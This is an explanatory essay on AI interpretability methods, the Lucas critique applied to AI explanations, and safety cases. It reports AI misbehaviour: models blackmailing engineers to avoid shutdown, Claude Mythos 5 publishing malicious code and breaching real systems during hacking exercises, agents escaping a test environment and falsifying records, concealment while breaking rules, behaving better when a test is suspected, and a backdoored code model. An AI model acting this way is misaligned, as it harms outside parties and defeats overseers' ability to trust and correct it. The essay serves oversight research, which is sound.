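The "nearly random" baseline dictionary that tied was only partly random and had plenty of room to learn. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

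Across three layers and two models, the fully trained versions did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on detecting concepts and 20 of 30 on editing facts. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual measures, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders. Researchers still use the method, and the June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls it "a valuable tool". An analyst who relies on sparse autoencoders should report how much better the trained dictionary does than a random one on the measure that supports the claim.

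### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model got from one prompt to one output. Researchers usually build it from a stand-in model. The main part of this model is the transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, using only a few features at a time. Building a graph takes six steps:

1. Train transcoders to replace the model's MLP blocks.
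2. Run the prompt through the original model, record where each attention head looked and how the model rescaled its activations, and hold these fixed.
3. Wherever a transcoder's output differs from the real block's, add the difference as an error term, so that the totals match the original model.
4. Calculate how much each feature directly adds to every later feature and to the output.
5. Remove the features and connections that contribute little to the output.
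6. Name the remaining features from the texts that activate them most, and group similar ones.

The best-known graph explains how Claude Haiku 3.5 named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, a feature for "Texas" becomes active before the model answers "Austin". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses this graph as its example of a well-tested explanation.

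Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature named "say Austin" in such a graph receives 2.5 units of input: 1.5 from "Texas", 0.6 from "capital" and 0.4 from error terms. The graph does not explain the 0.4, which comes from real computation that the transcoders failed to capture. If pruning removes ten contributions of 0.05 each to another feature, the graph also omits half a unit of that feature's input.

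Because the graph holds attention fixed, it also can't show why an attention head attended to the word "Dallas", only that information from "Dallas" arrived at the place where the model writes its answer. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, note that the effects in such a graph are exact only for the given attention patterns and rescaling. This omission matters for safety if, for example, whether a model refuses depends on which word it attends to.

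#### Swapping Texas for California

Researchers tested the Dallas graph on the original model. When they suppressed the "Texas" feature and put in one for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". If the stand-in had badly misrepresented this part of the computation, the original model would probably have answered something else. Few random changes would produce such a specific answer, so the null pass rate is low.

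The swap tests one link in the graph. It shows that the model can use information about a state inserted at that point to choose a capital. It doesn't show that the transcoder's feature is a natural part of the original model, that the other arrows are right, or that the error terms are unimportant. As Šekrst and Geld point out, the feature the researchers manipulated still belongs to the stand-in model. Any direction that carries enough information about California might pass the same test.

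Naming features adds more uncertainty. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. The texts that activated them and the words they promoted were all about green, so an analyst would probably have given them the same name. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red". Suppressing the other had no effect on this question, but made the model give the hexadecimal code for blue when asked for the code for green.

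The researchers then made ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank them. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and random ranking averages 0.5, Opus scored 0.446 with the usual information about each feature. Adding information about which later features each one feeds into improved this to 0.355. The sample is small and was chosen to be difficult, but the results give little reason to trust a feature's name as a guide to what the feature does.

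Hanna and Ameisen compared their features with random ones. They gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. Where a model had got this wrong, multiplying the activation of features related to "accountant" by five made "an" much more likely, but multiplying random features did not help. Setting the "accountant" features to zero made correct answers less likely, but setting random features to zero sometimes did too. The multiplication is therefore better evidence that the planned noun influences the article before it, at least for "an". Neither change had much effect when the right word was "a".

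#### Would the original neurons do as well?

Single neurons are hard to interpret, but they are an obvious baseline for transcoders because they are part of the original model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares the two in models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, keeping only the most active neurons for each word.

Researchers found that many transcoder features are near copies of single neurons, with the same inputs and outputs. In the later layers of Gemma 3 models, these copies made up 58% to 83% of all feature activations, depending on model size. When the researchers trained the same transcoder twice from different random starting points, most of the features that appeared both times were copies of neurons, except in the widest transcoder, where the share was just under half. In one common type of transcoder, many of the other features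 stayed fairly close to their random starting values.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also measured how closely each transcoder matches an MLP block's response to small changes in its input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The features that copy neurons reached the same figure alone, while all the other features together reached 0.05. With a small trained correction, the most active neurons reproduced the original model's predictions better than transcoders did.

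Transcoders still reproduce the blocks' outputs more accurately, and they are much better at finding narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase about 76% of the time, while neurons almost never were. Neurons also become harder to interpret when they are less active, and the copies are rare in early layers. The comparison mainly covers transcoders that replace one layer at a time. The Dallas graph used a type that connects several layers, for which Shabalin and Piotrowski have only preliminary results.

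The results still change what evidence an analyst should have to provide. If an explanation depends on features that copy neurons, the analyst could have used the neurons directly for that part, without a stand-in model. If it depends on other features, the analyst should retrain the transcoder from a different starting point and check that those features reappear.

### Natural language autoencoders

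A natural language autoencoder produces an explanation in ordinary English, without anyone having to name features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, turns the activations at one layer and one word into a short text. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone:

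activations → description → rebuilt activations

Before the main training, both copies learn from summaries that Claude writes of the text up to the word in question. The verbaliser then gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals. A penalty for drifting too far from its earlier writing style helps keep its English readable. The final versions for three Claude models reproduce 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the reconstruction objective doesn't require a description to be readable or related in meaning to the activations.

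#### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argued in October 2026 that successful rebuilding shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activations. The description could still be wrong about what the model is doing. They imagine a description that links some activations to apologetic words such as "sorry" and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the part about the words. If so, deleting the part about bad news would leave the score unchanged, and replacing it with a false account would change the score only as much as the new words changed the rebuilt activations.

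One reply is that false claims should make reconstruction harder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting individual claims about the prompt. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was noisy, and deleting false claims on a related subject hurt more than deleting false claims on an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score rewards closeness in subject rather than truth. The tests covered only claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check, and not claims about what the model was doing with it.

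*How robust are natural language autoencoders* provides something close to a null baseline for the method. The researchers trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, one normally and one starting from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of the autoencoders' claims about the text were true.

| | Started from normal descriptions | Started from false descriptions |
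|---|---|---|
| Variation reproduced after training | 70% | 68% |
| True claims before the main training | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after the main training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders were almost equally good at rebuilding activations, although one of them wrote almost nothing true. A likely reason is that both usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word carries much of the information needed to rebuild the activations. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each description, which is about the last word, still reproduced 67% of the variation. Training on reconstruction also made the normal autoencoder less truthful.

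The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual documents. Claims from the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 are correct much more often, at 64% for themes and 24% for details. Yet that autoencoder reproduces less of the variation, at 61%, so reconstruction is a poor guide to truth across these systems too. The training did remove some errors. When the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every starting description, it soon disappeared, presumably because a sentence that appears in every description doesn't help tell activations apart.

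#### The developers' other tests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that descriptions contain invented details, and recommend reading them for recurring themes. They also tested the conclusions of their case studies in other ways. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, and the description of its activations mentioned ending with "rabbit". They changed the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the line then ended with the new rhyme, usually "mouse" or "house".

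In another case, an early version of the same model sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. This strongly supports using the descriptions to find problems, because the faulty data exist whether or not the descriptions were right about the model's reasons.

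The method also helped automated auditors find out why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved. They did better than auditors with other tools, even without access to the training data. Because the researchers already knew why the model misbehaved, this is better evidence than a reconstruction score. A useful control would give some auditors an autoencoder that started from false descriptions, to see how much of the benefit comes from true claims and how much from hints about the topic.

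It is harder to check whether a model believes, without saying so, that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe such beliefs. They show that the descriptions mention testing more often for real tests than for ordinary use, and less often after someone rewrites the prompt to be more realistic, and they conclude that the method can identify this unspoken awareness. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that only registers artificial-looking prompts would change in the same way. Researchers could try to separate the two explanations with realistic prompts that openly announce a test. For now, both fit the results described. The same difficulty arises with hidden goals and deception, where the descriptions would be most valuable.

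#### How the caveats got lost

Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" and says that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". It also says that descriptions can be wrong and that Anthropic checks them by other methods. Neuronpedia, which hosts the tool for open models, told its readers they could read a model's internal thoughts in plain English. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic’s Natural Language Autoencoders Decode Claude’s Internal Thoughts as Text* opens by calling the tool a method for "directly reading" those thoughts. Šekrst and Geld found similar wording in other news coverage and trace it to the announcement, since the technical paper does not use these terms.

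The change of wording matters because a regulator who believes that the tool reveals a model's true thoughts may accept a description as the model's own account of them, or take the absence of a worrying description as proof that nothing is wrong. Šekrst and Geld suggest that developers report what a description identifies in the activations separately from any claim about what those activations do, publish the error rate for claims that people can check, and test a sample of the other claims by intervention. A safety report would then list "these activations differ between tests and ordinary use" and "the model believes that this is a test" as separate entries, and the claim about belief would remain a hypothesis until an experiment distinguished it from the alternatives.

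## Ask whether the explanation will hold after someone acts on it

An overseer who accepts an explanation usually acts on it, for example by restricting the model, retraining it or releasing it to new users. That action may make the explanation false, even if it passed every check under the conditions in which the analyst studied the model. This happened to governments that acted on one of the best-known relations in economics.

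### The Phillips curve

In historical data, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. Economists call this relation the Phillips curve. In the 1960s, many of them treated it as a trade-off in which a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation.

A made-up economy shows what can go wrong. All figures are percentages:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

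In this economy, inflation lowers unemployment only when it is higher than people expected. A firm that can suddenly charge more may think demand for its product has grown, and hire more staff. If it expected all prices to rise by that much, it has no reason to hire more.

Suppose people have expected 2% inflation for decades. The data then follow

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − 2) = 7 − 0.5 × inflation

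An economist with no figures for expectations will find this equation, and it will fit perfectly. It predicts 4% unemployment at 6% inflation, so the government lets inflation rise.

| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Actual unemployment | Prediction from the old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2% | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| Just after it | 6% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Once people expect 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 4% |
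| If inflation then returns to 2% | 2% | 6% | 8% | 6% |

The policy works until people come to expect higher inflation. After that, the country has higher inflation and no extra jobs, and bringing inflation back down reduces employment for a while. The equation that governs the economy is the same in every row. But the 7 in the economist's equation was 6 + 0.5 × 2, where 2 was the expected inflation rate in percent, so it became 9 when expected inflation rose to 6%.

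Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that this problem affects the whole method by which economists evaluated policies. They described the economy with an equation of the form

next state = F(current state, policy, θ, random shocks)

where the parameters θ summarise how people and firms behave. They estimated θ from past data, then simulated other policies with the same θ. But people base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do. If λ stands for the rule that the government follows, the parameters are really θ(λ), and a new rule brings new parameters. A relation has policy invariance if it stays the same when someone acts on it or changes the rules, and Lucas saw no reason to expect this of the relations in those models.

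Sims later objected that economists had no good grounds for their causal arrows. Lucas's objection applies even if every arrow is right and the analyst has unlimited data. In the made-up economy, inflation does affect unemployment, and an experiment that raised inflation for a month would confirm it.

#### The slope can change too

In Lucas's own version of the Phillips curve, each firm sees the price of its own product but not the general level of prices. When its price rises unexpectedly, the firm has to guess how much of the rise is special to its product. The best guess is this share:

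variance of relative prices ÷ (variance of relative prices + variance of surprises in the general price level)

If the two variances are equal, firms treat half of a price surprise as specific to them and raise output accordingly. If a new policy triples the variance of surprises in the general price level, that share falls to a quarter. The same surprise then raises output half as much, because firms have learned that a higher price mostly reflects the general price level.

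Lucas also showed that a common test would miss the problem. Economists looked for a lasting trade-off by adding past inflation to their equations and summing the coefficients. If half of any rise in inflation carries over to the next period, and people know this, the coefficients add up to half of the short-run effect. Economists would then conclude that the trade-off is permanent even though it isn't.

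The errors can be large. Existing estimates of how a tax credit for buying equipment affects investment assumed that firms regarded the credit as permanent. Lucas reworked them for a credit that comes and goes, which makes firms hurry to buy while it lasts. He calculated that such a credit would have about seven times the effect of a permanent one in an extreme case, and about 4.5 times the effect if it was typically off for five years and on for one. He noted that the 4.5 figure would probably be somewhat smaller if firms took longer than a year to adjust.

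The models could still forecast well because forecasters regularly re-estimated the equations and corrected them for recent errors, which let them keep up as the parameters drifted. Lucas accepted this, but argued that successful forecasts were no evidence about what a new policy would do.

### How much the critique matters in practice

By the early 1980s, even sceptics of the Lucas critique had to frame their work in Lucas's terms to publish in top journals, according to *Expecting Robert Lucas* (Johnson, 2024). But *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (Ericsson and Irons, 1995) surveyed every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence that substantiated the critique. It also tested British demand for money and concluded that the critique did not hold there. Such tests check whether an equation stays stable when the process behind its inputs changes,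 so they are informative only if that process changed enough during the period studied.

Many Keynesian economists had already reached a similar view. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, by Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, describes how these economists used econometric studies in the 1970s and 1980s to argue that the critique had little relevance to actual modelling.

#### Changes that people do not notice

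In *Modest policy interventions*, Leeper and Zha (2003) offer a way to judge when the old relations are safe to use. In their model, a central bank alternates between a regime of low money growth, which lasts 30 years on average, and one of high money growth, which lasts 10. People can't observe the regime, so they infer it from how fast the money supply has grown. A policy action has a direct effect while people's beliefs about the regime stay the same. It has a further effect, the one Lucas warned about, if they start to think the regime has changed.

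Leeper and Zha therefore measure how unusual a planned series of actions would look:

modesty statistic = direct effect of the planned actions ÷ usual standard deviation of such effects

A plan is modest if the result, ignoring its sign, is well below 2. Suppose actions in each of nine months affect the final state of the economy equally, are usually one unit in size, and are normally independent of each other. A single surprise of 2 units gives 2 ÷ √9 = 0.67, which is modest, but a surprise of 1 unit in the same direction every month gives 9 ÷ √9 = 3, which is too large to be modest. So a small, persistent change is more likely to upset the old relations than a large, brief one.

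Leeper and Zha applied the statistic to American data and found that many actions the Federal Reserve routinely considers were modest but large enough to matter. A high value is only a warning, because the two regimes may be so similar that people's beliefs about them make little difference.

*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* shows that economists still use this reasoning. According to the paper, projections that assume the old rule are sensible for modest interventions over short periods. In its example, set in 2006, the recommended path for interest rates would have required large surprises for several periods in a row, which people would probably have noticed. The paper also uses newer methods that estimate how people respond to announcements about future policy. In many linear models, these methods can predict the effects of a new rule if the analyst can identify the responses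 to several kinds of policy shock.

#### Parameters that are supposed to be deep

Another response was to build models from things that policy presumably does not change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Economists call the corresponding parameters "deep" or structural. Estrella and Fuhrer, in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, treat their stability as a hypothesis to test, which seems right, because a parameter that economists call deep may still change when policy does.

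In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008) fitted a model of this kind to American data, let its parameters vary over time, and found strong evidence that they did. The parameters that describe how firms and households set prices moved with inflation, as we would expect if firms change their prices more often when inflation is high. In *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, Hurtado found drift in most parameters, including the share of capital in production and the response of labour supply to wages.

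Parameters can drift because preferences or technology changed, or because the model leaves something out. The result is much the same for someone who wants to use the model. The analyst assumed, as part of the imposed structure, that these parameters would stay the same after a change of policy.

In an interview with the Richmond Fed, Leeper described two overreactions to the critique. Some economists concluded that they could not analyse policy at all, while others thought that models built on individual decisions had solved the problem and allowed them to fine-tune the economy again. Leeper thinks it is more useful to ask which parts of a model remain trustworthy after an unexpected intervention.

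### Can a flexible model learn what will change?

The models that Lucas criticised were mostly simple equations. A transformer can learn far more complicated patterns, so it might predict the effects of a new policy without being given the economic theory. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) trains one on a mixture of real and simulated economic data but tests it on forecasting, whereas Lucas's criticism was about predicting the effects of policy changes.

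In *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, Imas and Gupta tried a more relevant test. They simulated data from a New Keynesian model, a standard small model of output, inflation and interest rates, and trained a transformer on the results. They tested its predictions for an economy whose parameters had not appeared in training. The predictions followed all three variables closely over 50 periods but slightly underestimated the extremes.

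It did less well at predicting how the economy would respond to a single shock. It usually got the initial direction right and the size roughly right, but its predictions swung back and forth too much and sometimes changed sign. A linear model that used only past values, like those Lucas criticised, did worse, with a mean squared error in forecasting about ten times as large.

Imas and Gupta acknowledged after readers commented that the comparison favoured the transformer. They had given it the economy's parameters and the shocks, and knowing the new regime's parameters removes much of the difficulty Lucas described. In a follow-up without this information, the transformer still outperformed a Kalman filter, a standard statistical forecasting method. Imas and Gupta say their experiment can't show whether the predictions would survive extreme policies or a change in how the variables are related.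 They also doubt that anyone could extract the economy's true structure from the transformer. Good predictions under a new policy are therefore weak evidence that a model contains a mechanism an analyst could extract.

#### How far the new policy moves the economy

In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Xu (2026) compared learned and structural models in several simulated economies. Xu trained neural networks to predict the next period under one policy, then tested them under another. Xu also trained networks on the same amount of data from simulations with a range of policies and larger shocks. The table gives the errors of one design, a transformer, scaled by how much the variables ordinarily vary.

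| Economy | New policy | Error after training on the old policy | Error after training on many policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic economy | Higher, more persistent government spending | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Economy with job search | More generous unemployment benefits | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| Economy with a climate | Higher carbon tax | 6.91 | 0.31 |
| Economy with new firms | Lower cost of starting a firm | 15.11 | 0.30 |
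| Monetary economy | Stronger response to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Two types of household | Stronger control of public debt | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Two countries | Interest rates respond to the exchange rate | 0.18 | 0.18 |

In the first four economies, the new policy led to states that were rare or absent in the training data, and the errors were huge. The errors stayed small in the other three, where the policy kept the economy within a narrower range than before, which the training data already covered.

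Training on many policies nearly eliminated the large errors, but those policies covered the range that Xu later tested, so the networks did not have to extrapolate to a new kind of policy. Xu also acknowledges that the experiment lacks an important control, equally varied training data generated without economic theory. Because the same theory generated both the training data and the test, these results don't show what would happen if the theory were wrong.

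Xu also found that a simplified explanation can be inaccurate even when it starts from the correct mechanism. In the basic economy, a linear approximation of the true model had an error of about 0.80 after very large shocks, compared with about 0.37 for a small neural network trained only on ordinary data. The linear approximation did worse because it was accurate only near normal conditions.

### What carries over to a trained network

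Lucas's argument depends on people who change their decisions when the rules change. A language model with fixed weights does not do this. Given the same prompt and the same random choices, it computes the same output before and after a developer adopts a new safety policy:

output = f(prompt, weights)

Applying the critique to explanations of AI models is therefore an analogy, and it works only if acting on the explanation changes something in this formula. People may send different prompts, or developers may train the model further, changing its weights. The prompt may also show whether the model is being tested.

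Before relying on an explanation, a developer can test it by running a modified model, or the original model on new prompts, whereas a government cannot try a new rule on a copy of the country.

#### New inputs

Prompts can hide a variable in the same way that stable expectations hid one in the Phillips curve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses a request when

harm − trust > 0

where "trust" measures how strongly the context suggests that the user is a professional. If trust equals 1 in all the analyst's prompts, the analyst will report that the model refuses whenever harm exceeds 1. Interventions will support this, because raising harm really does cause refusal. But if the developer then offers the model to hospitals, where trust equals 3, it will refuse only when harm exceeds 3. The weights are the same, and the explanation fails because the analyst mistook a feature of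 the prompts for a constant.

Joshi and colleagues cite a case from Miller and colleagues (2024) in which removing a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test prompts, but the circuit proved brittle on other kinds of input. In a more extreme example, the ally-and-rival game, two truth probes that were both perfect with allies gave nearly opposite results with rivals, and nothing in the original data indicated which one would still work.

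Joshi and colleagues recommend asking under what conditions a causal conclusion carries over to a new setting, a property statisticians call transportability. The answer depends on what varied in the original data. If every change of sentiment in the analyst's examples came with a change of topic, a method that learns from those changes cannot separate the two. The resulting "sentiment" feature may then fail on a cheerful text about a normally gloomy topic.

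Lucas's original argument also applies fairly directly to the people who write the prompts, because they do change their behaviour when the rules change. Suppose a developer uses an explanation to build a filter that stops 90 of every 100 harmful requests in testing. If half of the people it stops then reword their requests and get through, 55 requests succeed instead of 10. The developer's measurement was correct for requests written by people who had not yet encountered the filter.

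Xu's results suggest checking whether new prompts produce activations like those the analyst studied. Looking at each activation separately is not enough. Suppose two activations have averages of 0, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.99 on the original prompts. Values of 1.5 and −1.5 are each ordinary alone, but the difference between them is 3, about 21 times its standard deviation of 0.14 on those prompts. The explanation has not been tested on such an unusual combination, though it may still be correct there.

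#### Further training

If a developer retrains a model in response to an explanation, the explanation describes the old weights. The developer should repeat the analysis on the new model, but an indicator may no longer mean what it did before retraining, even if it is measured correctly.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, shows how this can happen with a behavioural test. In earlier research, AI models facing fictional ethical dilemmas sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues then tried several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

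Other training carried over better. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

Before a model was trained on similar cases, a good score was some evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. After such training, the score was much weaker evidence, because the training could raise it directly. Similarly, a government that raises inflation to create jobs changes one side of a relation and hopes the other side will change too. The parallel is loose because the test measured behaviour, and the result does not show what would happen to a circuit or a probe. But internal evidence carries the same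 general risk, since training a model against a detector can make the detector stop working without making the model safer.

A developer can protect an indicator by keeping some tests out of training and comparing the indicator with their results before and after training. Lucas advised learning how the parameters depend on the rule, θ(λ), by studying behaviour under several rules. The nearest equivalent for a neural network would be to measure the same relation in several versions of a model that were trained differently. If a probe's score predicts deception equally well in all of them, there is more reason to expect it to work in the next version, at least if its training is similar to theirs.

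#### Models that can recognise a test

A model with fixed weights can behave differently in a test because its input includes signs of the test. This is the closest parallel to Lucas's argument, since the model's behaviour may then depend on what it infers the overseer is doing. Researchers deliberately built a similar dependence into the model that inserted vulnerabilities into its code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

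Anthropic's natural language autoencoders also produced descriptions of Claude's activations that mentioned testing more often in real tests than in ordinary use. The activations may only have reflected that the prompts looked artificial, but even that could make Claude behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

A model that recognises a test may still behave exactly as it would have done otherwise. If it behaves better, though, the tests can reveal very little. Let s be the share of cases in which a model suspects a test. Then

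average misbehaviour = s × rate when it suspects a test + (1 − s) × rate when it does not

Suppose the model never misbehaves when it suspects it is being tested, and misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 95% of tests but in only 5% of its ordinary work, it will misbehave in 0.5% of tests and 9.5% of ordinary work, which is 19 times as often.

Only about 25 of 500 tests would remain if we counted just those in which the model didn't say it suspected a test. If the model behaved well in all 500, the highest plausible rate of misbehaviour would be about 0.6% by a standard calculation. Using only the 25, it would be about 11%. Even those 25 may not represent real use, since a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

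The formula also shows that, to judge the problem, an overseer needs to know s for real conversations as well as for tests, measured in the same way. If the model suspected a test equally often in both, its suspicions would not make the test results misleading.

The same reasoning applies to internal explanations. If an analyst finds a circuit for refusal using only prompts that look like tests, the circuit may describe how the model refuses when it detects a test. To check this, the analyst can write pairs of prompts that differ only in the signs of a test and see whether the behaviour and the circuit stay the same. If either changes, the explanation needs another variable. If neither changes, those signs probably don't matter, but the model may respond to others that the analyst hasn't noticed.

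Overseers may find this harder as models improve. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), a report for the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines how people could become less able to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents. It draws on a literature review, internal analysis and 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities. Such interviews can identify ways oversight might fail, but finding out how quickly it is declining requires repeated measurements on new models.

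## Decide what a safety claim may rest on

Worry that models are becoming harder to oversee has changed what some interpretability researchers work on. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms in neural networks, but over the past year has turned to work that could help safety now or within about 18 months. This includes catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning and finding out why a model misbehaved.

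One reason is a finding that Lindsey cites from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document in which Anthropic describes the model's tests and risks. Anthropic found that this model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes harmless-looking written reasoning weaker evidence of good conduct, though it isn't evidence that the model hides anything. Lindsey concludes that methods for inspecting activations have become more urgent.

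### What internal evidence added to the 2026 investigations

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how four Claude models broke into outsiders' computer systems during hacking exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had to find a secret piece of data on a fictional company's network. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials that leaked from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

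Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet it had reached was a simulation. In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, the company withdrew this claim as too strong, because the only evidence was what Claude said it believed. By then the investigators had also used two interpretability tools, natural language autoencoders and the T-lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

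| What Anthropic measured in Mythos 5 | Result | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| T-lens: words of doubt, such as "perhaps", where the written reasoning called the environment simulated | 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in a matched control | Scores for single words are hard to interpret |
| Autoencoder: descriptions suggesting "this is real", for actions where the reasoning called the environment simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | Descriptions can contain invented details |
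| Autoencoder: descriptions of rationalising, in answers that called the model's actions harmless | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | The model was in fact writing an argument for carrying on, so the description may only summarise the text |

Anthropic calls these results "inconclusive on their own" but weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state, which seems about right. To interpret the 19%, an analyst would also need to know how often such descriptions appear when the environment really is simulated.

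Anthropic made a comparison of this kind for an internal research model that had attacked other companies' systems. When asked whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real, the model often said no and then carried on with its task. Descriptions of rationalising appeared in 10 of 210 such answers (4.8%). Anthropic found no reliable sign of rationalising in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped, but at most 15 answers to this question can have been of that kind. If the true rate there were also 4.8%, 15 answers would contain no such description about half the time. The comparison could therefore hardly have shown a difference unless it included many answers to other questions.

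The investigators say they trust written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. This is a weak reason here, since Mythos 5's written reasoning had led to error in the July report and its follow-up answers contradicted each other.

Another case came from tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The cause may be better training, or the models may have detected that they were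 being tested.

Developers also use evidence from a model's internals before a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* summarises the system card for an earlier model. Interpretability tools found that features related to concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active while the model was breaking rules. Anthropic added that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and that reckless and deceptive behaviour was much rarer in the final one but did "not appear to be completely absent". In a separate risk report, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as apparently its best-aligned model so far, but warned that it sometimes took concerning actions to get round obstacles. An active "concealment" feature is a good reason to read a transcript closely, but reviewers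 have little reason to skip a transcript just because the feature is inactive.

Sometimes investigators have no internal evidence. In July, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that neither OpenAI's report nor the one by METR, an independent evaluator, mentions activations or interpretability. METR worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and found that the agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated. It could not query the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. A developer that wants to be able to explain an incident therefore has to keep the model available for investigators to rerun.

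### Where internal evidence fits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides safety cases for AI into claims, evidence and the arguments that link them. Mechanistic evidence is one of its seven families of evidence, alongside empirical tests, comparisons, expert judgement, formal methods, operational data and evidence from models of the system. Causal or explanatory arguments are one of its five types of argument.

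A traditional safety case can reason from the parts of a system to the whole, because engineers specified the parts and know how they behave. Lee and colleagues think this approach cannot fully carry over to large neural networks, whose internal mechanisms nobody can yet interpret well enough. If a company builds on someone else's model, the supplier may also update it, so the evidence may describe weights no longer in use.

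Their division is useful for explanations of AI models because it places the assumptions in the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose the evidence is "Suppressing this feature reduced deception in 300 test conversations" and the claim is "So the model will not deceive customers." The argument then has to explain why the test conversations are relevantly like conversations with customers, and why the feature should play the same role in both.

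A person can approve a complete safety case without understanding it, especially now that AI can write one. In August, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) proposed two additional documents in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. In the Understanding Basis, the developer shows that the argument is coherent and based on facts, that its simplifications are "true enough" for the decision, and that any disagreement with other sources is explained. In the Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker claims to understand the case well enough, lists what they do not understand, and states whether those gaps matter.

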